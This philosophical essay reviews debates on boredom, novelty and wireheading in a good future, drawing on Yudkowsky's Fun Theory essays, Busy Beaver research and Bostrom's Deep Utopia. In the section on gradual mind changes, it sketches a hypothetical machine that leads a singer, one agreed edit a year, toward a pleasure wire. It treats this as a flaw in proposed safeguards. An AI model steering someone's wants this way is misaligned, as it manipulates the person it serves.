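If people eventually learned everything worth learning, every long life would fail a test that requires novelty, and permanent bliss might be the best thing left. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a simulated person named Peer devotes himself to carving table legs, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that Peer has exhausted everything better. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that Peer's exoself, the software that manages his mind, was picking tasks at random, which seems to fit Egan's text better. Yudkowsky's question of whether people would run out of things worth learning still matters for those who may live for millions of years.

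He uses the Rubik's Cube to show how learning uses up fun. A person solving their first cube discovers "operators", sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place, and learns that some positions are impossible to reach. Solving a second scramble reveals less, and even a four-dimensional cube would probably offer no insight as basic. Cleverer minds learn faster, so they seem to have less fun ahead of them.

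Fun problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. A chimpanzee, for example, can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy, while others that used to be hopeless become merely very hard. Inventing group theory is easier for someone who has already solved the cube. A larger or better-designed brain extends the range of fun problems further.

Yudkowsky expects this range to grow faster than anyone can use it up. The number of problems a mind can represent grows as 2 to the power N, where N is roughly the mind's size. Most of these problems are trivial, hopeless, or duplicates that teach the same lesson, which leaves far fewer that are fun. Even if the number of fun problems grew only as N squared, he thinks a mind that stayed at one level would have more of them than it could handle. When N is 100, for example, there would be 10,000 fun problems among about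 10³⁰ possible ones.

The argument depends on what N measures, which he doesn't specify. If N is the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain, N squared is 10²⁸, and a person who solved one problem a second would need about 300 billion billion years to finish. If N is 1,000, the problems would run out in less than twelve days at that rate. The comparison therefore shows only that slow growth could be enough.

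In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) consider more formally whether a mind could run out of fun. They imagine a table with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information. A cell is "true" if that mind would have fun processing that information. A mind can never run out of fun if its row contains infinitely many "true" cells. They could not prove that the whole table contains infinitely many, let alone that any human's row does.

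### Busy beavers

Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that there are only so many deep insights, and that people who had learned them all would have only trivial facts left to discover, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He argues against this with an analogy from the theory of computation.

A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The number of "states" measures the size of the table. Some machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for N is the most steps any N-state machine can run on a blank tape and still stop. No program can calculate all these numbers. If one could, it could be used to determine whether any given machine ever stops, because an N-state machine that runs for more steps than the Busy Beaver number for N will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can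 determine this for every machine.

Yudkowsky suggests that each new record-holder may therefore do something that no earlier lesson covers, which would make the series an endless supply of insights. He calls this suggestive but "not conclusive". Researchers have since learned much more about the numbers he gave in 2008.

| States | Longest run, as known in 2008 | Longest run, as known in late 2026 |
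|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 6, 21 and 107 | Unchanged |
| 5 | Believed to be 47,176,870 | Proved to be 47,176,870 |
| 6 | At least about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ | More than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

In the last entry, 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The full expression is a tower of tens whose height is another such tower, whose height is 10↑↑8. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the previous record, from 2022, had more digits than the universe has atoms. An anonymous contributor broke that record in June 2025 and set a higher one nine days later.

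*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case with a computer-verified proof covering 181,385,789 machines. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a loop.

This result supports both halves of Yudkowsky's argument. Surprises keep turning up, but only about one machine in 14 million needed its own proof, because general methods handled the rest. Someone working through the machines one by one would spend nearly all her time on work as repetitive as carving table legs.

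The six-state machines look richer. One of them, Antihydra, is equivalent to a puzzle a child could follow. A sequence starts at 8. Each even number is multiplied by 3/2 to get the next, while each odd number is tripled, reduced by 1 and halved, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The puzzle is whether there will ever be more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The answer is almost certainly no, but nobody has proved it. Blanchard and colleagues predict that the sixth Busy Beaver number will never be proved, though they note that another researcher predicted the same of the fifth in 1990. *BB(6)*, a page kept by bbchallenge, the collaboration that proved the fifth, lists 608 essentially different machines as unsolved as of 30 October 2026.

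Yudkowsky admits that an eternity spent on slightly larger Turing machines may not sound like an adventure. The Turing machine analogy is evidence that there will always be more to learn, but weaker evidence that learning will stay enjoyable.

### Why boredom can't be just a means

An intelligent machine has to explore to find better ways of reaching its goal. In a later Fun Theory essay, Yudkowsky argues that such a machine seeks novelty only for as long as exploring helps it reach that goal.

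Suppose a machine is built to maximise the singer's pleasure, and its best method gives her 90 units an hour. An hour spent on an experiment gives her nothing, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method that gives 91. The experiment loses her 90 units and gains her, on average, a thousandth of a unit for every hour she has left. It is worth doing if she has more than about 90,000 hours, or ten years, to live. If she is immortal, the machine will experiment for much longer. But as it approaches the greatest pleasure her brain can produce, the chance of an improvement falls towards zero, and the machine eventually repeats its best method forever.

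Yudkowsky imagines aliens without human boredom who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over, while unconscious machines search for a better one. They might instead turn themselves into hedonium. Humans probably evolved boredom because it made them explore, but people now value novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. A superintelligence would have to share that value or defer to it, and wouldn't acquire it just by being intelligent.

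The desire for novelty also has to be selective. Yudkowsky exempts low-level processes such as breathing and cell division, which have too few variations to avoid repetition but support everything else. He also exempts high-level activities such as thinking, learning from evidence and caring about other minds, which stay the same while leaving room for an immense variety of particular thoughts and friendships. He argues that people should seek novelty between these levels, where they choose what to do with their time. Superficial changes, such as slightly different colours in a video-game level, don't count as novelty.

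Yudkowsky illustrates the top level with a conscious chess computer that finds every game different until it watches its own program run. It then sees the same routine evaluating positions again and again, which ruins chess for it. He has a small fear that understanding intelligence might have a similar effect on him, though he doesn't expect it to.

A hedonist might claim one of these exemptions for bliss, arguing that pleasure, like breathing, can continue in the background without becoming boring. The exemption would cover a woman who feels wonderful while she learns a new piece, but not one who lies motionless, because her bliss supports nothing else. One reader proposed a simpler exemption for anything that serves a person's goals. That would be a worse safeguard, because someone whose only goal was bliss could never count as bored.

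### Bostrom's cup of tea

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom guesses that objective interestingness will peak around the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps stay very high for a decade or so, and then fall below its level in even the most stagnant periods of human history, because the most important discoveries will have been made. An individual life has a similar problem. A one-year-old with a toy xylophone is learning faster, relative to what she already knows, than she ever will again. If the rate of learning were all that mattered, life would get worse from infancy onwards. Bostrom suggests that the greater sophistication of what adults can do may compensate for their slower learning.

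Bostrom also questions whether everything good has to be new. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* quotes his example of a cup of tea. Decades of study might exhaust what a person can get out of Shakespeare, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier. Even a life that had stopped developing could stay varied, like "a living kaleidoscope" whose fixed rules keep producing new patterns.

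Yudkowsky could accept the tea, since a life can include repeated pleasures without consisting of them. Peer's mistake was to let making table legs take over his life. But if tea is acceptable, so is a weekly evening of artificial bliss, provided that it doesn't create a craving. The novelty rule therefore excludes a life spent wireheading more clearly than it excludes occasional wireheading.

The kaleidoscope is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view. Its patterns keep changing, but after a while they may teach nothing, much like his recoloured video game. Bostrom goes further when he considers whether art might run out, suggesting that people could adjust their criteria of interestingness so that ever finer differences counted. An exoself could make Peer fascinated by the grain of each table leg in the same way. This would keep people interested, but it would mean abandoning the standard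 by which Yudkowsky judged Peer.

Bostrom doesn't settle how much interestingness is worth compared with other good things. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book, complains that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for what is missing but doesn't explain how to weigh the two. Another reviewer, in the Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2024), was confused about which kind of interestingness to value.

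### Whether people want this much novelty

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or just his own. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year, but for status rather than for anything they could learn from it.

Yudkowsky asked whether these people also watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. He thought their lives looked repetitive only from Hanson's distance. Another commenter compared people who happily play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and thought the second group's kind of fun would be wasted on the first. Someone replied that devoted players notice finer details, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*. Someone else sensibly objected that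 if rewatching a film counts as novelty, the word no longer means much.

Hanson's examples count against the demanding version of the rule, on which people must keep gaining new insights. The singer may love singing the same carols every December because they are the same. A weaker version, that people don't want one identical experience forever, is easy to reconcile with these examples. It rules out a single repeated pleasure but permits a life of varied pleasures from which people learn nothing.

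Ziesche and Yampolskiy count an activity as fun if a mind can learn from the information involved and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the process anyway ("process fun"), as when someone returns to a favourite painting in a different mood. This describes human enjoyment better than Yudkowsky's rule does, but it is a weaker safeguard. Peer enjoys the process of carving, so making his 162,329th table leg could count as fun.

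*God mode is boring*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that interestingness matters apart from pleasure. It compares 100,000 monks in permanent meditative bliss with a galaxy of wars, intrigues, great art and slavery, in which the average life is barely worth living. The essay predicts that most people would rather the galaxy existed, even if they wouldn't choose to live there. It offers no survey to support this, and the concession about living there weakens the example, because people may want the galaxy only as a story in which others suffer. The essay calls interestingness "a luxury good", since a person being tortured would gladly settle for boredom.

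The essay makes a better case for challenge. Video-game players who use a cheat code to become invincible soon find the game spoiled, because nothing they do affects whether they win. The essay also borrows a thought experiment from the writer Alan Watts, in which you can dream anything you like every night. Watts thought that after enough nights of perfect pleasure, you would start to ask for surprises and then risks. If he was right, some people who chose bliss would eventually choose to leave it, but only if their pleasure still allowed them to get bored.

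### Puzzles that nobody needs solved

One of Yudkowsky's readers couldn't see why solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" was better than carving the nth table leg. Another compared an eternity of useless theorems to the punishment of Sisyphus and found it more horrifying than hedonium.

The Busy Beaver project is a partial answer. Hundreds of people joined, and most contributors had no academic post. They evidently found the problem worth their time, though nobody needed the number for anything practical. Unlike Peer, they also built on each other's discoveries and found something nobody had known before.

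A superintelligence could take that last reward away. According to bbchallenge, AI already helps with a substantial share of the remaining six-state machines, and a far more capable system might solve a problem before people properly understood it. Bostrom imagines that AI could also edit new knowledge and skills directly into people's brains, which would make study unnecessary. The reader who objected to random problems anticipated this too, arguing that once people can copy an insight from brain to brain, anyone who learns it slowly is only pretending that the fast way doesn't exist.

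This is a serious difficulty for challenge, but less so for novelty. The singer can still learn something new to her even if a machine knew it first, just as students today enjoy 2,000-year-old proofs. Whether her effort would have any point is a separate question, which Bostrom tries to answer with games and other invented purposes. Yudkowsky says that novelty is only one dimension of fun and that Peer is doing more than one thing wrong.

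### Editing boredom out

The simplest way around the rule is to remove boredom from people's minds. The philosopher David Pearce expects technology to make boredom "neurochemically impossible". *Utopic Nightmares*, another LessWrong post, recommends considering its removal once further progress no longer improves people's lives enough to justify less than perfect pleasure. It argues that people already avoid company that makes them miserable, so removing a useless emotion would only extend what they do now. If everyone's genes and upbringing were optimised as well, it concludes, the result would be a paradise of identical people. The poster reported being horrified at first, but discounted that horror for much the same reason that Yudkowsky discounts the horror of a Last Judge.

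A commenter replied that boredom needs no cure because interesting problems never run out. Kurt Gödel showed that no fixed list of axioms can settle every question in mathematics, and other fields may be just as rich. The poster wondered whether solving these problems was any more exciting than calculating the next digit of pi. The commenter pointed out that one known procedure produces every digit of pi, whereas finding further Busy Beaver numbers requires new mathematics.

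The poster then asked whether, if the exciting truths did run out, the commenter would accept a technology that produced the same thrill directly. The commenter would rather die, and regarded a life that had stopped changing as morally equivalent to death. The commenter admitted that this was a value judgement, and the poster still couldn't see what made such a life so bad.

A follow-up post tried to explain this with a small model. Let V be the number of different futures a person can reach. At each step, her pleasure is the change in V plus a constant, c. When V stops changing, her pleasure is just c. For humans c seems to be negative, which is why being stuck hurts. Editing out boredom raises c, so she feels better even though her situation hasn't changed.

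The follow-up also argued that boredom is useful. Some computer search methods sometimes accept a worse result, because a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre solution and miss a much better one. Boredom may help people in the same way by pushing them out of comfortable routines. The poster answered that a superintelligence could do the searching for them.

That answer defeats the argument from usefulness. In Yudkowsky's story, the aliens' machines do exactly this while the aliens replay their favourite level. The model doesn't help either, because a hedonist can say that the pleasure is what matters and V is only a way of getting it. The remaining claim is that people value novelty for itself. As with other values, this is a good reason not to remove someone's boredom without her knowledge, but a much weaker reason to stop her from having it removed if she understands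 all this and would be happy to lose it.

### An endless menu

A machine could also leave people able to get bored and keep varying their pleasure. Bostrom's version of wireheading is already varied. As the *Book Review* describes it, a person might walk through the woods at sunrise feeling a blend of the joy of a first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity, and a saint's religious ecstasy, then feel a different blend in the afternoon.

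This would satisfy anyone who objects only to repetition. Whether it meets Yudkowsky's standard depends on whether the walker learns anything. If the machine supplies Einstein's excitement without any physics, the new blend is no more novel than a change of colour in the same game. If it also supplies the physics, and she works through it, she has something much better than wireheading. A middle case is a machine that teaches her truths about bliss itself, such as how one blend differs from another. A wine connoisseur learns in much the same way, and it is hard to see why the rule should allow that but forbid learning about bliss.

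A machine could also get around the rule by erasing memories. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer could solve his problem by becoming so stupid that every table leg was an exciting challenge again. Similarly, a machine could give the singer the same wonderful day over and over, erasing her memory of it each night so that she had everything to learn again in the morning. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only the lessons she keeps, though she might reasonably want an exception that let her forget a favourite novel and read it again.

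## Limiting help, temptation and changes to minds

Several of the Fun Theory essays discuss what a powerful helper should be allowed to do, rather than what people's lives should contain. A machine that erased the singer's memory every night would break the essays' rules, no matter how much she learned each day, because it would be tampering with her mind before trying to improve her surroundings.

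### A gift of $250

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if nobody interferes, so it gives you $250 and leaves. In one sense you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, since you would have only $250 if you now stopped working. But in another sense you had no influence over the result, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole $1,000,000.

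A more generous AI might give everyone $1,000,000, whatever they are going to do. Its gift would be 4,000 times as large, but every dollar you earned would make you a dollar richer.

| What you earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
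| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Yudkowsky concedes that this is an odd thing to care about. If the generous AI had chosen its gift because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would have controlled the result, though you would have received the same money and done the same work. He accepts that your preference would therefore depend on how the AI made its decision as well as on what it did. He wouldn't mind who cured cancer as long as someone did, but he does mind whether he makes his own fortune. One reader suggested asking instead what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, a simpler test that doesn't require looking inside the AI.

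The same reasoning applies to pleasure. Suppose a machine wants the singer to end each day with at least 70 points of happiness out of 100. If a bad rehearsal leaves her at 40, the machine stimulates her brain to add 30 points, and if a good one leaves her at 65, it adds 5. She feels the same every Thursday night whether or not she has practised. If the machine added 30 points every day instead, she would have 70 after the bad rehearsal and 95 after the good one, and her singing would still affect how she felt. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against small doses that cancel out her bad days than against a larger, constant lift. It gives little reason to oppose a permanent lift in everyone's mood, unless the lift is so large that good and bad days both reach 100.

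Yudkowsky's solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then stop adjusting individual lives. He took the idea partly from law, after learning that courts follow precedent because predictable law lets people plan. He also expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody prays to gravity to ignore an aeroplane, because gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. People learn how gravity works and use it. The new rules, like the background rules he had suggested for CEV, should be stable and simple enough for people to learn and use in the same way.

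One reader compared this to welfare payments, and preferred a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks to an official who tried to improve him. Another doubted that good rules could be simple, because injury and injustice are not concepts in physics, so a rule against either might need something intelligent to apply it. Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them.

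Stable rules could still include a red button that gives perfect bliss to anyone who presses it.

### The red button

Yudkowsky argues that real people can suffer from options they never take, though a perfectly rational person could ignore a button she didn't want to press. Losses hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please, so someone who chooses one dessert from a menu of fourteen may dwell on the thirteen she gave up. He also recalls an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or were never offered one. This evidence looks weaker now than in 2008. A reader soon pointed to research suggesting that large menus often do no harm, and psychologists have had trouble reproducing results like the cookie experiment's.

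His example from video games doesn't depend on those experiments. In it, every level of a game has an always-visible corridor that bypasses the enemies and holds everything you would win by fighting them. Even if you never use it, you may enjoy the game less. A reader recognised this from playing *Skyrim* on a hard setting. The difficulty made the game more satisfying, but the reader was tempted to lower it after every hard battle or lost companion.

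The red button would be like this corridor, but present throughout the singer's life. She might spend a month on a difficult passage, knowing that the button could give her more satisfaction in a second than singing it well would. This would probably spoil the month more for some people than for others, since many people live near temptations without thinking about them much.

A greater danger is that she presses it once and never wants to stop. *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky's summary of the essays, takes its example from the Golden Oecumene, the society in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. Its citizens have access to fully realistic virtual worlds and very addictive drugs, so their willpower must never fail. *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* (MinibearRex, 2013), a short account of the essay behind this rule, adds that such constant sternness may not be much fun. It may also be impossible,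 since if the singer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in on any given day, she would have about a 97 per cent chance of giving in within a century.

Some readers objected that Wright's citizens can sign a "werewolf contract", which authorises someone else to keep them away from addictions by force. They can sign it while their resolve is strong and be protected when it later weakens. Reason describes a milder version by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who imagines a card that shops must swipe before selling someone cigarettes, alcohol or heroin. The card enforces limits the customer set for herself, so nobody else decides what is good for her. The singer could lock the button on a good day, but a neighbour who never thought to do so would have no protection.

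### A lock that takes decades to pick

Yudkowsky would not leave safeguards to the individual. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he says he designed his earlier proposals for the future to look safe, with everything voluntary and all exits clearly marked. He later came to think that a benevolent superintelligence might decline to offer some choices at all.

Yudkowsky proposes that "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks". The machine would not wire the singer on request, sell her the equipment, or tell her where her pleasure centres are. If she wanted a wire, she would have to learn neuroscience and build one. For the most dangerous powers, the machine might ban standard textbooks, so that she had to make the discoveries herself. Yudkowsky hopes that by the time people can build something dangerous without help, they will understand how they could hurt themselves with it.

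Yudkowsky distinguishes between refusing to give people a dangerous power and stopping them from using one they have grown into. The latter may be too much interference. This distinction is the closest the essays come to a rule on chosen wireheading, and it is not a ban. Someone who kept growing more intelligent would probably be able to wirehead herself eventually.

The lock would work well against a request made at midnight after a bad rehearsal, because the singer's exhaustion would pass long before she learned the skills it requires. A patient hedonist or a reckless expert could still get through, since the lock tests skill and not judgement. Robert Heath, for example, had the expertise to put electrodes in patient B-19's brain, but that didn't make the experiment wise. One reader remarked that being able to recreate a power from scratch isn't a strong sign that someone will use it well.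 Another remarked that changing a brain is easier than working out afterwards what has gone wrong with it.

The lock might also be hard to maintain. Olds and Milner discovered rewarding brain stimulation by accident. To prevent such accidents, the machine would have to keep people from doing much ordinary brain research, including research that helps the sick. *Eutopia is Scary* mentions that Yudkowsky got "enough flak" when he argued for getting rid of textbooks.

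### "Somebody's fault"

Yudkowsky defends withholding options by comparing it to gravity, which keeps people from floating into space and dying without giving them a choice. People don't consider gravity tyrannical, and anyone who studies hard enough can build a spaceship to escape it. But nobody decided to create gravity. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) points out that unless the machine deceives people about their world, they will know that whatever they can't have is "somebody's fault".

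Alicorn worries less about wireheading than about a machine refusing to help her. Yudkowsky admires hunter-gatherers for whittling their own flutes, and wants people in a good future to do more for themselves. Alicorn would like to play the flute now and put off whittling until her seventeenth century of life. If a machine could give her a flute and wouldn't, she would resent the whittling as she resented busywork at school. Her only response to the rule that the future should hold pleasant surprises is a long scream, and she doubts that any list of rules could suit everyone.

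One commenter suggested that the world could give her a flute at the start and make her work for other things. That would mean a machine designing different obstacles for each person, which is close to the individual management that stable rules were supposed to replace.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the essays teach readers to notice what is wrong with imagined utopias and were never rules for an AI to enforce. In his view, the builders of an AI should give it a way to work out what the rules ought to be. This is a fair reading, but it leaves the singer's protection to a procedure such as CEV, which would provide no lock if extrapolated people didn't want one.

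Alicorn's complaint is much stronger for flutes than for wires. Flutes are harmless, so restrictions in proportion to danger would leave them unlocked. For wires, a lot depends on whose standard justifies the lock. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) asks whether the person is mistaken by a standard within her own point of view, which includes her ideal self, or only by one from outside it. Refusing the singer's midnight request is internal paternalism if she would agree with the refusal the next morning.

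In *Against Autonomy*, Conly defends coercion on similar grounds, arguing that people choose so irrationally that a government can often advance their own goals by stopping them from acting on their decisions. This argument gives no reason to keep a wire from someone whose considered goal is bliss, and might even favour steering her towards a better wire. Keeping the wire from her for her own good requires a standard of her good that doesn't depend on her goals.

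### Keeping the Minds off the field

A superintelligence that enforced these safeguards would be far more capable than anyone it served. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that human-level people shouldn't have to share a playing field with such a machine. His example is the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks, where superintelligent Minds run the ships and cities and help people get whatever they ask for. The Culture's citizens are beautiful and healthy, usually live for about 400 years, and have glands in their brains that release euphoric drugs on command.

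Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same flaw as C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children defeat the White Witch with the help of Aslan, a talking lion who could have defeated her without them. Banks writes that the Culture's only justification for its hedonistic life is its good works among less advanced civilisations. But the Minds could do this work better and faster, so the people have "cute little roles" that exist mainly to make them feel needed. If those roles lost their appeal, people could still get pleasure from their drug glands. Banks's characters still play games and have adventures, but he needed them to do so for his novels.

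Yudkowsky would rather start with a superintelligence that has no consciousness and doesn't meddle, and let people grow more intelligent until they can decide for themselves whether to create Minds. He also mentions giving people emotions such that being unnecessary doesn't bother them, which looks a lot like altered-want wireheading.

Not everyone sees the problem. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) quotes Banks telling CNN that he would absolutely live in the Culture, his "secular heaven". One of Yudkowsky's readers thought humans would need Minds to protect them from people who seek power. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, whoever grows fastest will overshadow everyone else, and that it would be odd to limit one person's intelligence because others weren't ready.

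Even a machine that doesn't intervene in people's choices has set the limits on them. One reader of *Free to Optimize* wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI dreams up" (FAI means friendly AI). Suppose the machine predicts that 30 per cent of people will end up wireheaded if the lock on wireheading takes ten years to pick, and 2 per cent if it takes thirty. By choosing the lock, it also chooses roughly how many people will be wireheaded.

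The $250 example suggests a partial remedy, because an AI has less control over a person's future if it predicts that future in less detail. The AI could rely on rough forecasts for the whole population and never work out how a given lock would affect the singer, which would leave her future up to her. To control the total, people would also need the power to change the lock.

### Surroundings first, then small changes

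*Changing Emotions* illustrates the dangers of altering minds with the example of a man who would like to be a woman for a week. Yudkowsky thinks that changing the man's mind as well as his body would mean rearranging trillions of connections in his brain. Doing this all at once might produce a different person, while doing it gradually would require a working brain at every intermediate stage, none of which evolution has tested. A transgender reader objected that the essay treats gendered behaviour as hard-wired at birth, but the general warning doesn't depend on that assumption.

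Yudkowsky writes that emotions are among the most dangerous things to alter: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Even if the singer planned to return to normal after a week of bliss, he sees no obvious reason why that plan should bind the person she had become. *31 Laws of Fun* therefore advises changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small mental changes to large ones. If the singer is miserable after rehearsals, the machine should consider changing her working hours or her conductor before altering her brain.

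This is a good reason not to impose a wire or suddenly rewrite someone's desires. It is less useful against a machine that makes changes gradually. *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions* recommends creating new emotions slowly, conservatively and with superintelligent help, but the helper may be what is leading the singer astray. For example, it might offer her one improvement a year.

| Year | Change | Why she agrees |
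|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter working hours | She is too tired to sing well |
| 2 | Less dread of sight-reading | She has always hated the dread |
| 3 | Less disappointment after mistakes | It keeps her awake at night |
| 4 | More pleasure from imagining music | She can enjoy it on the bus |
| 5 | Less loneliness | Her two best friends have left the choir |
| 6 | Less boredom | She now spends most evenings at home, imagining music |
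| 7 | A wire | Nothing else appeals to her as much |

She agrees sincerely every time, and none of her reasons is foolish. The machine followed the rule that it should improve her surroundings first. Read strictly, that rule would also require it to look for new friends for her in year 5 before editing her mind to reduce her loneliness, and the search might bring her back to the choir. But if the search failed, the edit could go ahead. The preference for small changes doesn't stop her either, because by year 7 the wire is only a small change from how she already lives. Stable rules don't stop her, since "everyone may have one small improvement a year" is a stable rule.

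The difficult lock does best. She couldn't have made any of the edits to her brain herself, so a strict lock would stop her in year 2. It would also deny her relief from a fear that people today would see a therapist about. If the machine relaxed the lock for small edits, all of them up to year 6 might get through, and small edits can add up quickly. If the machine removed 3 per cent of her remaining attachment to everything except pleasure each month, less than 3 per cent of it would be left after ten years.

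A safer rule would measure the total change since year 1. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested copying how computers go back to the old screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new one. Edits to the singer's mind could also wear off unless she confirmed them. They would all have to wear off together, because otherwise the edits from years 2 to 5 would influence her decision about year 6. Her old dread and loneliness would return for a while, which might be cruel, but she could then look at her quiet evenings at home and decide whether to keep them.

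It would be kinder to tell her in year 1 where the changes were likely to lead. If she loved the choir, she could accept the shorter hours and refuse the rest. A convinced hedonist could hear the same forecast and accept everything, so the warning would protect only people who would object to the outcome. Warning her also conflicts with other Fun Theory rules. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends that people not know exactly what improvements the future holds, and warns that telling them truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help. A machine that applied that advice too broadly might not warn her about year 7.

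## Allowing pleasure but adding to it: the first three layers of Bostrom's defense

Yudkowsky's locks and stable rules limit what a machine may do to the singer and what she can easily do to herself. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom instead counts bliss as good and looks for other good things that people could have along with it.

### When nothing needs doing

Bostrom calls his subject "the problem of utopia", meaning the problem people will face once they have solved all the others. He distinguishes two ways they could become unneeded.

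In shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply than people. An accountant loses her job, and wanting more money won't get it back. Bostrom told Greenberg in the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024) that two billionaires might keep lengthening their yachts because each wants the longest in the world, but nobody would hire humans to build them if machines did it better. Bostrom considers this problem fairly superficial. The accountant still has her garden and her friends, and a culture that taught people to enjoy leisure could help her use her time well.

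In deep redundancy, her unpaid efforts become pointless too. Matthew Hammerton's review of Bostrom gives the example of exercise. If tiny robots can condition her body while she sleeps, she can get just as fit without going to the gym.

People face deep redundancy in a post-instrumental utopia, where human effort serves no practical purpose. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's example of a machine that raises children so well that parents would be "slightly harming" a child by doing it themselves. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their own minds, so a father who felt hurt at being unnecessary could take a pill to stop feeling that way.

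Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He asks whether people without these necessities would be bored out of their minds or "just become contented pleasure blobs". The second outcome seems more likely, because people who can edit their minds can get rid of boredom.

### Pleasure as the first ring

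Bostrom's answer is a "five-ringed defense", five kinds of value that could survive in such a world. The first ring is pleasure. He doesn't ban wireheading, and he counts pleasure that lasts and has no side effects as a large good. He told Greenberg that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite" as a topic but might turn out to be the single most important thing. Scott Alexander, in his *Book review* for Astral Codex Ten, treats pleasure as a limit on how badly utopia could go, because people who can't find anything else to do can at least live in perfect bliss.

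Bostrom has several reasons to distrust the contempt many people feel for artificial pleasure. One is that they judge it by drugs and pornography, which are poor imitations of what would be possible. Much of the horror of addiction comes from illness, squalor and neglected children, which safe wireheading would not cause. But Bostrom draws on that horror himself when he explains to Greenberg why the other rings would improve on pleasure alone. He describes a junkie on a "flea-infested mattress in a dark room", and the squalor makes pleasure look worse than it is.

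He also thinks that people who despise this kind of pleasure might change their minds if they tried it. That would be weaker evidence than it sounds because, as with Carlsmith's bliss machine, they might have become addicted rather than discovered something.

Bostrom's best reason is that a future can be interesting to look at without being good to live in, and the reverse. A film of a woman lying in bliss would be dull to watch, but her life could still be good for her. Alexander, by contrast, wanted Bostrom to include stories set in utopia. He doubted that he could write one himself about lives that outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful, and he considered this a fair test of Bostrom's vision. The test seems too strict, since decades of contented marriage would make a dull novel too. But Bostrom's distinction removes only one bad argument against bliss, that it would be boring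 to watch. The singer would still refuse the wire because she would lose the choir.

### A letter from someone already there

Bostrom used to be more openly enthusiastic about pleasure. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as one of the reader's possible future selves, pleading with the reader to make that future real. The letter recommends three transformations: defeating disease and ageing, expanding the mind beyond that of any human genius, and raising well-being. Bostrom calls pleasure the "magic ingredient" of life in this future, where people sprinkle it in their tea.

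*Reinventing Cockaigne*, a critique named after the medieval dream of a land of plenty, reads this vision as mainly a promise of a great many pleasurable experiences and finds nothing unusual in it. The letter puts pleasure at its emotional centre, but the future self has also read every library and has ideas that no human could form. The letter also warns against crude wireheading. It says that all emotions have a function, so people should remove the painful ones carefully and only once they are wise enough, because "fools will build fools' paradises".

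The letter also shows, probably by accident, how persuasive someone can be after her wants have changed. The future self promises that anyone who visited for a day would call the place home, and that the way there can be as gradual as growing up, with no precipice. The singer who accepted one small improvement a year until she wanted a wire could sincerely write the same letter in year 8, and her earlier self would still have no reason to follow her.

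*Deep Utopia* is more guarded than the old letter. Bostrom told Greenberg that he wasn't trying to sell utopia, and the writer Calum Chace was frustrated that the book had so little of the letter's enthusiasm.

### Something to enjoy and something to do

Bostrom's second ring, which he calls experience texture, attaches pleasure to something worth attending to, such as beauty, a truth or someone's goodness. This addresses the common complaint that a wired person's pleasure isn't about anything. He points out that some traditional ideas of heaven work this way, with the blessed feeling love and happiness as a result of contemplating God.

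For the singer, this might mean hearing a Bach mass with a much better ear, following every voice at once, and being overjoyed by it. Alexander imagines machines giving people the taste of a great critic such as Harold Bloom, and then he imagines minds that can appreciate art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

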